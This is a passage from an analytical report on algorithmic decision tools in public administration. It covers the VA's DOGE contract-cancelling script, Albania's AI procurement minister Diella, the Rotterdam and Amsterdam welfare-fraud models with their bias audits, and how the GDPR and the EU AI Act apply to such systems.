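Looking up the contract values would have been easier and more accurate. ProPublica traced some of the errors to outdated versions of contracts and others to irrelevant numbers on the page, and reports that the correct values were already available in public databases such as USAspending. According to *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, agencies must report their contracts to the Federal Procurement Data System, the government's authoritative source, which supplies USAspending. The auditors matched DOGE's list of cancelled contracts to these databases to check its claimed savings, so this kind of matching is practical.

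A lookup program would use the contract number to find and copy the recorded value. If the number is wrong, the program will usually find no match, and a person can investigate. A language model that misreads the value gives no such warning.

GAO's earlier reports found significant quality problems in the USAspending database, and an analyst using it still has to choose the right column. Suppose the VA places a $50,000 order under an agreement that allows up to $20 million of orders. Both figures are correct, but cancelling the order can save at most $50,000.

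Even without a lookup, simple arithmetic would have exposed the $34 million values as errors. At that price, 1,100 contracts would be worth $37.4 billion. VA had announced on 3 March that its roughly 90,000 contracts were worth more than $67 billion, so about 1% of the contracts would have accounted for over half of the money. Counting repeated values would have exposed the errors even faster, because 1,100 unrelated contracts are very unlikely to have the same price.

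Correct contract values would probably not have shortened the list of "munchable" contracts by much, because the second prompt included the contract's text, not the facts extracted in the first step, and mentioned price only for maintenance contracts. The wrong values could still have misled anyone who used them to estimate savings or decide which contracts to review first. Lavingia said VA employees later corrected the errors.

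### Which faults a tabular method would have avoided

| Fault | Would a tabular method have avoided it? |
|---|---|
| Invented or misread values | Yes, by looking them up |
| Reading only the first pages | Partly, because federal records cover the whole contract but leave out much of its detail |
| An outdated language model | Yes, although a newer language model would also have made fewer errors |
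| Conflicting instructions | Partly, because a program can list every contract that matches two conflicting rules |
| No definition of essential work | No |
| Rushed human review | No |

Boosted trees would have been a poor replacement for the second prompt because they need labels, and no existing record showed which contracts the VA could safely do without. If DOGE had used its earlier cancellations as labels, the trees would have learned to reproduce those choices, including any bad ones.

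Hand-written rules would have been more useful. Federal contract records include a code for the type of product or service, so the VA could have protected all maintenance of medical equipment with one rule. The rule would have treated every contract with that code the same way, and hospital managers could have checked the list of protected codes in advance. It would still have missed miscoded contracts, and a broad code could have protected some wasteful ones.

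A language model could then have helped with contracts whose codes were too vague. A current model can read a whole contract and would be more likely to find the sentence that describes ceiling lifts as critical safety devices. But it could not determine from the contract alone whether a hospital had enough employees to take over the work. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told ProPublica that this judgment requires a sophisticated understanding of medical care, management and staffing. Someone would have to give the model that information or make the decision without it.

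### Did human review catch the errors?

Lavingia had little time, but his main defence is that the tool only produced a list for people to check. He said no contract ended without human review. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. In a blog post quoted in Nextgov's *VA-based DOGE associate gets ‘the boot’ after publicly discussing his work* (2025), he wrote that agency heads had made the real decisions.

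The VA gives a similar account. Its press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, called the use of AI a "commonsense precedent" and said that contracting experts, senior leaders and the employees responsible for each contract reviewed every decision, ProPublica reported. The tool could not have led to the 585 cancellations that the VA announced on 3 March, because Lavingia had not yet arrived. ProPublica found at least two dozen cancelled contracts on the tool's list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. Their presence on the list does not prove that the tool caused the cancellations.

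Review works only if the reviewers have enough time and information. Before Lavingia joined, one employee had a few hours to justify keeping a contract, and an internal email limited justifications to 255 characters, or about two short sentences. The VA's inspector general examined the cancellations in a report issued in September 2026. *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* (Heckman, 2026) reports that some employees had only hours to do hundreds of reviews. A person with eight hours for 200 contracts, for example, would have less than two and a half minutes for each, which isn't long enough to read most of them.

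Congress had asked for that report. In a June 2025 letter published by the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs (2025), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King told the inspector general that most of the more than 650 cancelled contracts seemed to be for direct services to veterans or critical operations. They also asked who had approved Lavingia's code, what instructions he had received and how the VA had protected personal data. The VA had given Congress a list of more than 445 cancelled contracts, but the senators found so many errors in it that they doubted the whole document.

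The inspector general's figures support part of the VA's defence. *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year* (Mordowanec, 2026) reports that of 2,210 contract actions under review, the VA ended 435 and either reinstated the other 1,775 or never ended them. About 80% of the proposed cancellations therefore did not last. The total of 2,210 is close to the number of contracts the tool flagged, but the two lists may not be the same, so 80% is not the tool's error rate. The percentage also doesn't show whether the VA kept the right contracts.

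The report found that the cancellations generally met the legal requirements. These are easy to meet, because the government may end a contract "for convenience" whenever that is in its interest. As the watchdog group POGO points out, such a termination does not show that the supplier committed fraud or did poor work. The VA could have followed the rules and still cancelled a service that its hospitals needed.

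Inflated values also appeared outside Lavingia's tool. The VA first reported that its cancelled contracts were worth $120.9 billion, but they were worth $1.1 billion, according to *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (Oliverio, 2026). GAO found a similar problem in the savings that DOGE published for the whole government, which included $1.7 billion for a military health contract that nobody had cancelled or reduced. No evidence connects these figures to the language model. A government can exaggerate savings without one, and replacing the model with a database would not have prevented that.

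### Diella, Albania's AI minister

Diella began as a chatbot in January 2025. Albania's National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella would be the minister for public procurement. The law firm Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) describes Diella's main task as assessing every bid independently and objectively. Rama promised that public tenders would be "100% free of corruption", AP reported.

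The appointment changed less in law than Diella's title suggests. Tirana Times (2025) reported that the presidential decree made Rama directly responsible for Diella, so a person is still accountable for what the system does.

In 2026 Rama presented a more cautious plan. A central body, the Centralised Purchasing Operator, would buy on behalf of ministries, and AI would help analyse risks, draft documents and run tenders. According to *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, from the government's Media and Information Agency, technology will support every stage but people will still make the decisions. Rama said the government was now ready to start building the new electronic procurement system, so the system in which Diella was supposed to assess bids did not yet exist.

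| Part of the plan | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chatbot | Launched in January 2025 |
| Centralised Purchasing Operator | In place, and included in planning for next year's budget |
| New electronic procurement system | Construction about to start |
| A digital file on each company, drawn from more than 40 public registers | Promised |
| Help with specifications, cost estimates and bid evaluation | Diella "being prepared" |
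| Auditable decisions | Promised, without full details |

The timetable is also uncertain. In an undated announcement from the Media and Information Agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, says the target for bringing AI into procurement is autumn of the following year. The announcement was online by early September 2026, so the target is autumn 2027 at the latest. UNOPS, the United Nations procurement agency, has agreed to give the purchasing body six months of technical support.

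The most concrete promise is that companies would no longer have to collect certificates for each bid, because the system would retrieve the information from public registers. This is record linkage, which does not need a language model and should be fairly easy with the official company IDs that Muca and colleagues used. The linked records could also support ordinary red flags for the risk analysis. A language model would be more useful when officials draft specifications or compare long bids.

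Rama also gave figures to show that Albanian procurement had already improved. Purchases without a prior notice fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year. In 2025, 23% of contracts received only one bid, compared with 32.3% in the EU. The single-bid figures come from the EU's procurement data space, and countries may differ in what they upload to it. Diella cannot have caused these results, because it was not yet assessing tenders.

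The promise that decisions will stay human does not settle how much officials' review will affect them. Rama said that Diella would oversee the examination and evaluation of bids. If Diella recommends a bid and an official approves it, the official has formally made the decision. But an official with two minutes for each tender would be in much the same position as the VA's reviewers. A record of how often officials reject Diella's recommendations, and why, would show whether their review makes a difference.

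### The investigation of the agency behind Diella

Prosecutors are investigating AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, for rigging its own tenders. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarises the findings of the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists. Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of favouring a criminal group in return for kickbacks. They have charged the agency's director and deputy director and the owners of two technology companies. Authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles and money.

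At the time of that August report, prosecutors had not indicted any of the accused. The contracts for developing Diella were not among the suspect tenders, so the case is not evidence that anyone tampered with the system. The investigation continued, and on 26 August police arrested a businessman whom prosecutors describe as a central figure in the group, according to Tirana Times' *Was a Key National Security Institution Penetrated by Organized Crime?* (2026).

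Much of the alleged scheme happened outside the documents that an AI evaluator would read. Tirana Times reported that prosecutors say the group used threats and violence to make rival companies withdraw their appeals. Prosecutors also say that some companies took part in tenders only for show, and they suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped to stop appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. An evaluator that compared the remaining bids fairly could still have chosen the group's company every time.

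A table of past tenders might have held more useful evidence. If companies withdrew 12 of their 15 appeals against one buyer but only 10% of appeals elsewhere, that would be a good reason to investigate. Another would be a group of companies that often bid together while the same one kept winning. Investigators outside AKSHI could run both checks without a language model.

### What outsiders could check

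Anyone could see from the published VA code that the tool read only the first 10,000 characters and that its instructions conflicted, but the code alone did not reveal the incorrect $34 million values. GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* explains that a source gave the reporters an SD card containing the code, some early results and the flagged contracts. The reporters found the incorrect values by checking those results. This kind of error is much harder for outsiders to find when an agency publishes its prompt but not its results.

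Publication also helps people who want to influence the tool. After Lavingia posted the script, VA contractors asked him how to keep their contracts. They could have learned from it to put the words "direct patient care" on the first page. A lookup is harder to influence this way because a supplier cannot change the value in a federal database by rewording its contract.

A search found no published code, prompts, test results or technical description of Diella's procurement work, so outsiders cannot yet make even the first of these checks. Before the new system handles live tenders, Albania could run it on completed ones and publish the prompts, the recommendations and the officials' original decisions. Once it is in use, a body other than AKSHI should keep the records, because prosecutors suspect the agency's managers of rigging tenders.

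## Can auditable models be held to account? Dutch welfare systems and European law

The VA tool and Diella were both hard for outsiders to check, and this difficulty is a common reason for preferring a simpler model. The argument has four premises:

1. A classical model is accurate enough for the task.
2. Anyone with the model and the data can rerun its decisions.
3. An auditor can check its reasons.
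4. A generative model adds risks, such as invented facts and answers that change between runs, without doing the task any better.

If all four are true, an agency loses nothing by choosing the classical model.

The first and fourth premises are fairly well supported for payment fraud, where boosted trees learned from hundreds of thousands of labelled rows. They are weaker when an agency has only a dozen confirmed cases, or when the evidence is a specification written to suit one supplier. Even then, a language model can read the specification and record what it finds in a new column, which boosted trees can use for scoring. The argument then applies only to the scoring.

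Whether a model is accurate enough depends on what happens to the people it flags, so outperforming a language model is not enough to establish the first premise. The second and third premises establish that someone could check the model, but not that anyone will. Rotterdam and Amsterdam both used classical models to select welfare cases for investigation, and journalists later examined both in detail.

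### What makes a model auditable

Auditability has at least five parts. The table compares a language model rented from a company, a boosted ensemble with hundreds of trees, and an inherently interpretable model, meaning one that a person can read in full.

| Part | Rented language model | Large boosted ensemble | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | Only while the company keeps it available | Yes, if the agency keeps the file | Yes, if the agency keeps the file |
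| Repeatable output | Often not | Yes | Yes |
| Faithful explanation | Its stated reasons may not match its behaviour | Partly, through summaries such as Shapley values | Yes, the model is its own explanation |
| Testable bias | Yes, with repeated runs | Yes | Yes, and some causes are visible |
| Known inputs | The prompt, but not what the model learned in training | Yes, if the agency keeps the data | Yes, if the agency keeps the data |

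An agency can improve the first column by running an open-weight language model on its own computers. It can then keep the file and remove most of the random variation. But the model may still be sensitive to details that should not matter, such as the order of a table's columns.

The language model's output also depends on its training text, so an auditor who sees only the prompt cannot tell whether text about a named supplier affected the result.

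Two of the five parts depend mainly on record-keeping. If an agency retrains its boosted trees every year and deletes the old model file, nobody can rerun last year's decisions.

### Rudin's objection to explaining black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues against relying on explanations added after the fact in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). An explanation that matched a model perfectly could replace the model. One that matches in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the person reading it may not know which those are.

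This applies most directly to explanations that use a second, simpler model to imitate the first. Shapley values come from the scoring model itself, but they also omit information. Suppose two models both give a contract with no red flags a risk of 5 and a contract with two flags a risk of 65. The first adds 30 points for each flag, while the second adds 60 only when both flags are present. For the contract with two flags, each flag has a Shapley value of 30 in both models. But removing one flag would lower the risk to 35 in the first model and to 5 in the second. A supplier who wants to know what would have changed the result can't learn it from the Shapley values.

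Rudin also argues that interpretable models are often as accurate when the columns have clear meanings. Many models may fit the same data about equally well, so one of them is likely to be simple. In Rudin's example, three short rules using age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in US courts.

The procurement studies do not settle whether this is true of contracts. Bogotá's random forest predicted overruns much better than logistic regression, but possible leaks in the data may have favoured the forest. The study also did not test the more flexible kind of interpretable model that Amsterdam later used.

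### Rotterdam: a model that outsiders could test

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a gradient boosting machine to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The consulting firm Accenture helped build it. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes how journalists obtained and tested the model for an investigation published with WIRED in 2023.

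The model had 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions, and used 315 columns of data. These included age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills, the length of a person's last relationship and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. The city investigated the people with the highest scores, about 1,000 a year on average. Investigators visited some of them at home and reportedly counted the toothbrushes, while others had to send in bank statements.

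The model was not very accurate. Rotterdam's evaluation found it 50% better than choosing people at random. Random checks found some breach of the rules, including honest mistakes, in about 21% of cases. If the 50% refers to the share of investigations that found a breach, investigating 1,000 people selected by the model would have found about 315 breaches, compared with 210 in a random sample of the same size. About 685 of the people the model selected would have been investigated without any breach being found.

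Its training data also poorly represented the people it scored. Age was by far the most important column, and younger people received higher scores. But only 52 people in the training data were under 27, whereas a representative sample as large as the training data would have had about 880.

To measure bias, the journalists made two copies of the training data. They set everyone's gender to male in one copy and female in the other, then ran both through the model. Everything else stayed the same, so any difference in the scores came from the gender column. They repeated this with other columns and combinations of columns.

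| Comparison | How many times as likely to be flagged |
|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.25 |
| Poor Dutch and good Dutch | 2.22 |
| Mothers with money problems and men with the opposite characteristics | Almost 3 |
| Migrant mothers and single Dutch men | More than 5 |

The language result is especially troubling because language can be a proxy for ethnic origin. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had found that selecting people as high-risk because of their language is indirect discrimination.

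These tests show how the model used its columns, but not whether it made more mistakes about some groups than others. To measure that, the journalists needed to know which people had broken the rules, but Rotterdam did not give them this information. Some of the altered records may also have described unlikely people, such as a 60-year-old with a small child.

The journalists could do all this because the model was a file that always gave the same row the same score. Getting the file was much harder than running it. Lighthouse Reports (2023) sent more than 100 information requests across a dozen countries, and only Rotterdam provided this level of access. The city refused to release its training data but accidentally disclosed them in the source code of some charts.

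The audit also covers only one version of the model, used in 2020 and 2021. The city retrained it every year, and about 30% of the columns had changed since the 2017–18 version. Someone flagged in 2018 would need the model from that year to check their score.

Rotterdam's code contained a test for whether the model flagged some groups too often, but the city confirmed that it had not used the test. In 2021, according to an article on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website, government-backed auditors found that residents could not tell whether the model had flagged them, and that some of its data could lead to biased results. The city paused the model that year, and says its own checks had also found bias that it could not remove.

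Versluis (2025) used the published material to replicate and extend the model for a bachelor's thesis on its fairness at Delft University of Technology. But for most of the four years the model was in use, the people it affected had no practical way to check it.

### Amsterdam: readable, corrected and still biased

Amsterdam tried to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, screened new welfare applications and flagged those that needed investigation. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of its investigations, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

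Smart Check used only 15 features, none of which directly recorded gender or ethnic background. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* lists addresses, family composition, income, assets and earlier welfare claims among the system's data. Some of these could still act as proxies for the characteristics the city left out.

The model was an explainable boosting machine. It also adds up many small trees, but in the basic version each tree uses only one feature. The trees for each feature add up to a single curve, which a person can plot and read:

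log-odds = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + ... + f₁₅(x₁₅)

Here b is a starting value, each x is a feature, and each f is that feature's curve. Suppose b is −0.4. An applicant's assets add 0.5, an earlier application adds 0.3, the number of past addresses adds 0.1, and the other features add nothing. The total is 0.5, which converts to a risk score of 0.62. Smart Check flagged scores above 0.56, so it would flag this application. Without the earlier application, the total would be 0.2 and the score 0.55, below the cut-off. A caseworker could explain this to the applicant and check the arithmetic by hand.

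The model was easy to read but still treated groups differently. The city first ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. The table shows the published percentages for Dutch and non-Dutch citizens as numbers per 1,000 people.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Needed investigation | 470 | 597 |
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
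| Wrong flags as a share of everyone | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags as a share of people who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Whether the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants depends on the measure. Non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged, but a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. The city chose the first percentage in the table, the share of all applicants in a group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

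No choice of cut-off could have made every measure equal. If P is the number of people in a group who need investigation, N the number who don't, TP the correct flags and FP the wrong ones, then

FP/N = (P/N) × (FP/TP) × (TP/P)

The terms on the right cancel to give the one on the left. If two groups have the same ratio of wrong to correct flags (FP/TP) and the same recall (TP/P) but differ in P/N, the share of innocent people flagged (FP/N) must differ too. The formula therefore rules out equality on all three measures when P/N differs. It does not prove the stronger claim by Lighthouse Reports that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another, because a bad model can improve on several measures at once.

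The largest gap was between people with Western and non-Western nationalities, who were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged. To reduce it, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. A standard formula for such weights is

weight = (group's share × label's share) / share of cases with both

Suppose 40 of 100 past cases concern non-Western applicants, 50 needed investigation, and 26 are both. Each of those 26 gets a weight of (0.4 × 0.5)/0.26, or 0.77. The 14 non-Western cases that did not need investigation each get 1.43. The two sets of non-Western cases now have the same total weight, and the same calculation balances the Western cases. The model can no longer learn from the weighted data that one group needs investigation more often.

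This removed most of the difference in wrong flags between Western and non-Western applicants. But the share of flags that were wrong now differed more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and the model became less fair to full-time parents, a group the city had not tried to correct for.

### Why Amsterdam stopped the pilot

From June to August 2023, the corrected model screened all new applications, and its flags now led to real investigations. The bias reversed, so that Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The city also carried out more investigations than before, but the chance that an investigation found a problem barely changed. In late November 2023, the city announced that it would drop the project.

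The excess investigations probably arose because the training data overrepresented cases that needed investigation. These made up more than half of the data, whereas caseworkers had previously flagged only about 7% of recipients. If half the training cases need investigation but only 7% do in practice, a score of 0.56 means about a 9% chance that a case needs investigation. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags.

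The new bias is harder to explain, and part of it may have been chance. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 12.3% of the men and 15% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. The 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −0.7 to +6.1 percentage points, so a pilot of that size could not show whether the model treated women worse. Finding no gap in a small pilot would also be weak evidence that the model was fair.

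The city also couldn't compare the model well with its caseworkers, because the model replaced their screening entirely during the pilot. The caseworkers had been biased too, wrongly investigating women more often than men before the pilot. If the city had randomly sent half the applications to caseworkers and half to the model, it could have compared them under the same conditions.

Amsterdam was unusually open. It gave journalists the code and documents immediately, and ran their tests on private data that it could not legally share. But even a simple model is hard to audit if nobody keeps the exact data, and Amsterdam could not recreate its original split between training and test cases. Some of its figures for the corrected model also did not match its own published report.

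Paul de Koning, who worked on Smart Check, saw it as progress towards a fairer and more transparent system, while Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate, thought it threatened welfare recipients' rights in a way that no technical change could fix. Both views appear in an account on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website, from an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. Accuracy and readability do not settle their disagreement, because the sufficiency argument compares ways of scoring people and cannot show that a city should score them at all.

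A language model would not have solved Amsterdam's main problem either. The training labels came from past investigations, and the city admitted that deciding which cases were worth investigating was partly subjective. Any model trained to reproduce those decisions could have learned any biases in them.

### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, already covers scores like these. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions include decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards.

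In Rotterdam and Amsterdam, a person investigated each flagged case before the city changed or refused a benefit. After the EU Court of Justice's December 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency, such an investigation may not be enough to avoid Article 22. SCHUFA had scored a loan applicant, and a lender had refused the loan. The agency argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because the lender could not give one and the agency would not have had to.

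A welfare office that cut benefits whenever a score was high could not avoid the rule by having an official sign each decision. The SCHUFA ruling does not settle whether a score that only starts an investigation has a "similarly significant" effect. A request for one missing form probably does not, but a home visit might.

A second ruling, on Dun & Bradstreet Austria in February 2025, explains what people are entitled to know about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of a credit agency's automated check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the agency had used their data to reach the result. Providing a complicated formula does not meet this requirement, but explaining how different data would have changed the result may. If the agency claims that an explanation would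 reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides what to disclose.

This favours models like Smart Check but does not require them. "Without your earlier application, your score would have been 0.55 and we would not have flagged you" is close to the kind of explanation the court described. An agency can also calculate the effect of such a change for a large boosted ensemble by editing one column and rerunning the model. It can try the same with a language model, but it would need repeated runs to separate the effect of the edit from random variation. The language model's own explanation of its output would be weaker evidence.

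### Which integrity systems the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act lists certain uses of AI as high-risk. These uses remain legal, but the systems must meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. The classification depends mainly on what a system is for, so a language model and a logistic regression with the same purpose fall under the same rules.

The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the European Commission would apply the list. A search found no final version by early December 2026, so the details could change.

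| Use | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Flagging people's benefit claims for a fraud investigation | Yes |
| Police profiling of possible suspects | Yes |
| Checking companies' claims for reimbursement | No |
| Ordinary compliance checks by tax or customs officials | Generally no |
| Finding suspicious patterns of transactions | No, unless the system also assesses personal characteristics |

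The first row describes Smart Check almost exactly. The European Commission's example is a system that flags benefit applications for investigation, after which a caseworker decides whether there is fraud. The Commission considers this high-risk because a flag can delay or stop a payment. Rotterdam's model would probably fall into the same category, because the list also covers systems used to reduce or reclaim benefits.

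Adding a human reviewer does not change the classification. The Act exempts some systems that only perform narrow or preparatory tasks, but never systems that profile people, as both Dutch models did. Profiling means using personal data to assess or predict someone's behaviour or circumstances.

The exemption could matter for language models that prepare documents. Under the draft, a system that summarises medical reports for a caseworker can be exempt if the caseworker still checks the reports, but a chatbot that gives legal answers about a particular person's claim is high-risk. If a language model extracts facts from an application and a boosted-tree model uses them to score the applicant, the draft treats the two as one high-risk system, so an agency could not avoid the rules by dividing the work between them.

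### When the rules apply

Most of the high-risk requirements were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies them to the listed uses from 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A welfare model introduced in 2027 could therefore operate for almost three years before it has to meet the requirements.

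Most of the harmonised standards for AI are still missing. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports only one, on quality management.

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a listed high-risk system significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organisation that made the decision for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so someone could use it if an official stopped their benefit after the system flagged them. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

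It is unclear when people can start using this right. The 2026 regulation sets no new date for Article 86, so the general date of 2 August 2026 still applies. But the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027, and an agency could argue that nobody can use the right before then.

The same regulation makes bias testing easier by giving more organisations a legal basis, under strict conditions, for processing sensitive data such as ethnic origin when they need it to find and correct bias. A city that removes ethnicity from its model still needs such data to check whether an address or a language score acts as a proxy for it.

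### A procurement score that only prompts an audit

A model that scores companies' contracts and sends the riskiest to an auditor would probably not be high-risk under the AI Act. Procurement is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and under the draft guidelines, the listed uses that concern natural persons do not cover systems that assess only companies. A system that flags benefit claims can be high-risk even though its flags, like the contract scores, only prompt an investigation. Some hand-made scores, such as a simple count of red flags, may fall outside the Act altogether, because its recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people.

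The classification could change if police or prosecutors used the model to profile the people behind a company. A score based on bid prices and deadlines assesses a contract. If prosecutors searched for suspects by adding directors' criminal records and personal connections, the system could fall under the law-enforcement heading. For a company with one owner, scoring the firm may differ little from scoring the person.

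The GDPR protects people rather than companies, so it covers sole traders and named owners. But a score that leads to a genuine audit before any penalty is unlikely to count as a solely automated decision. That would be harder to argue if the agency suspended a sole trader's payments automatically, or if auditors had two minutes per case and nearly always followed the score.

A company that a model wrongly flags therefore usually has no right to an explanation under either law. It can challenge a later exclusion or penalty under procurement or administrative law, but by then the agency may have retrained the model or changed the data. If the agency stored the model version, the company's data as it stood that day, the cut-off and the score for each flag, the company or a court could reproduce the flag years later.
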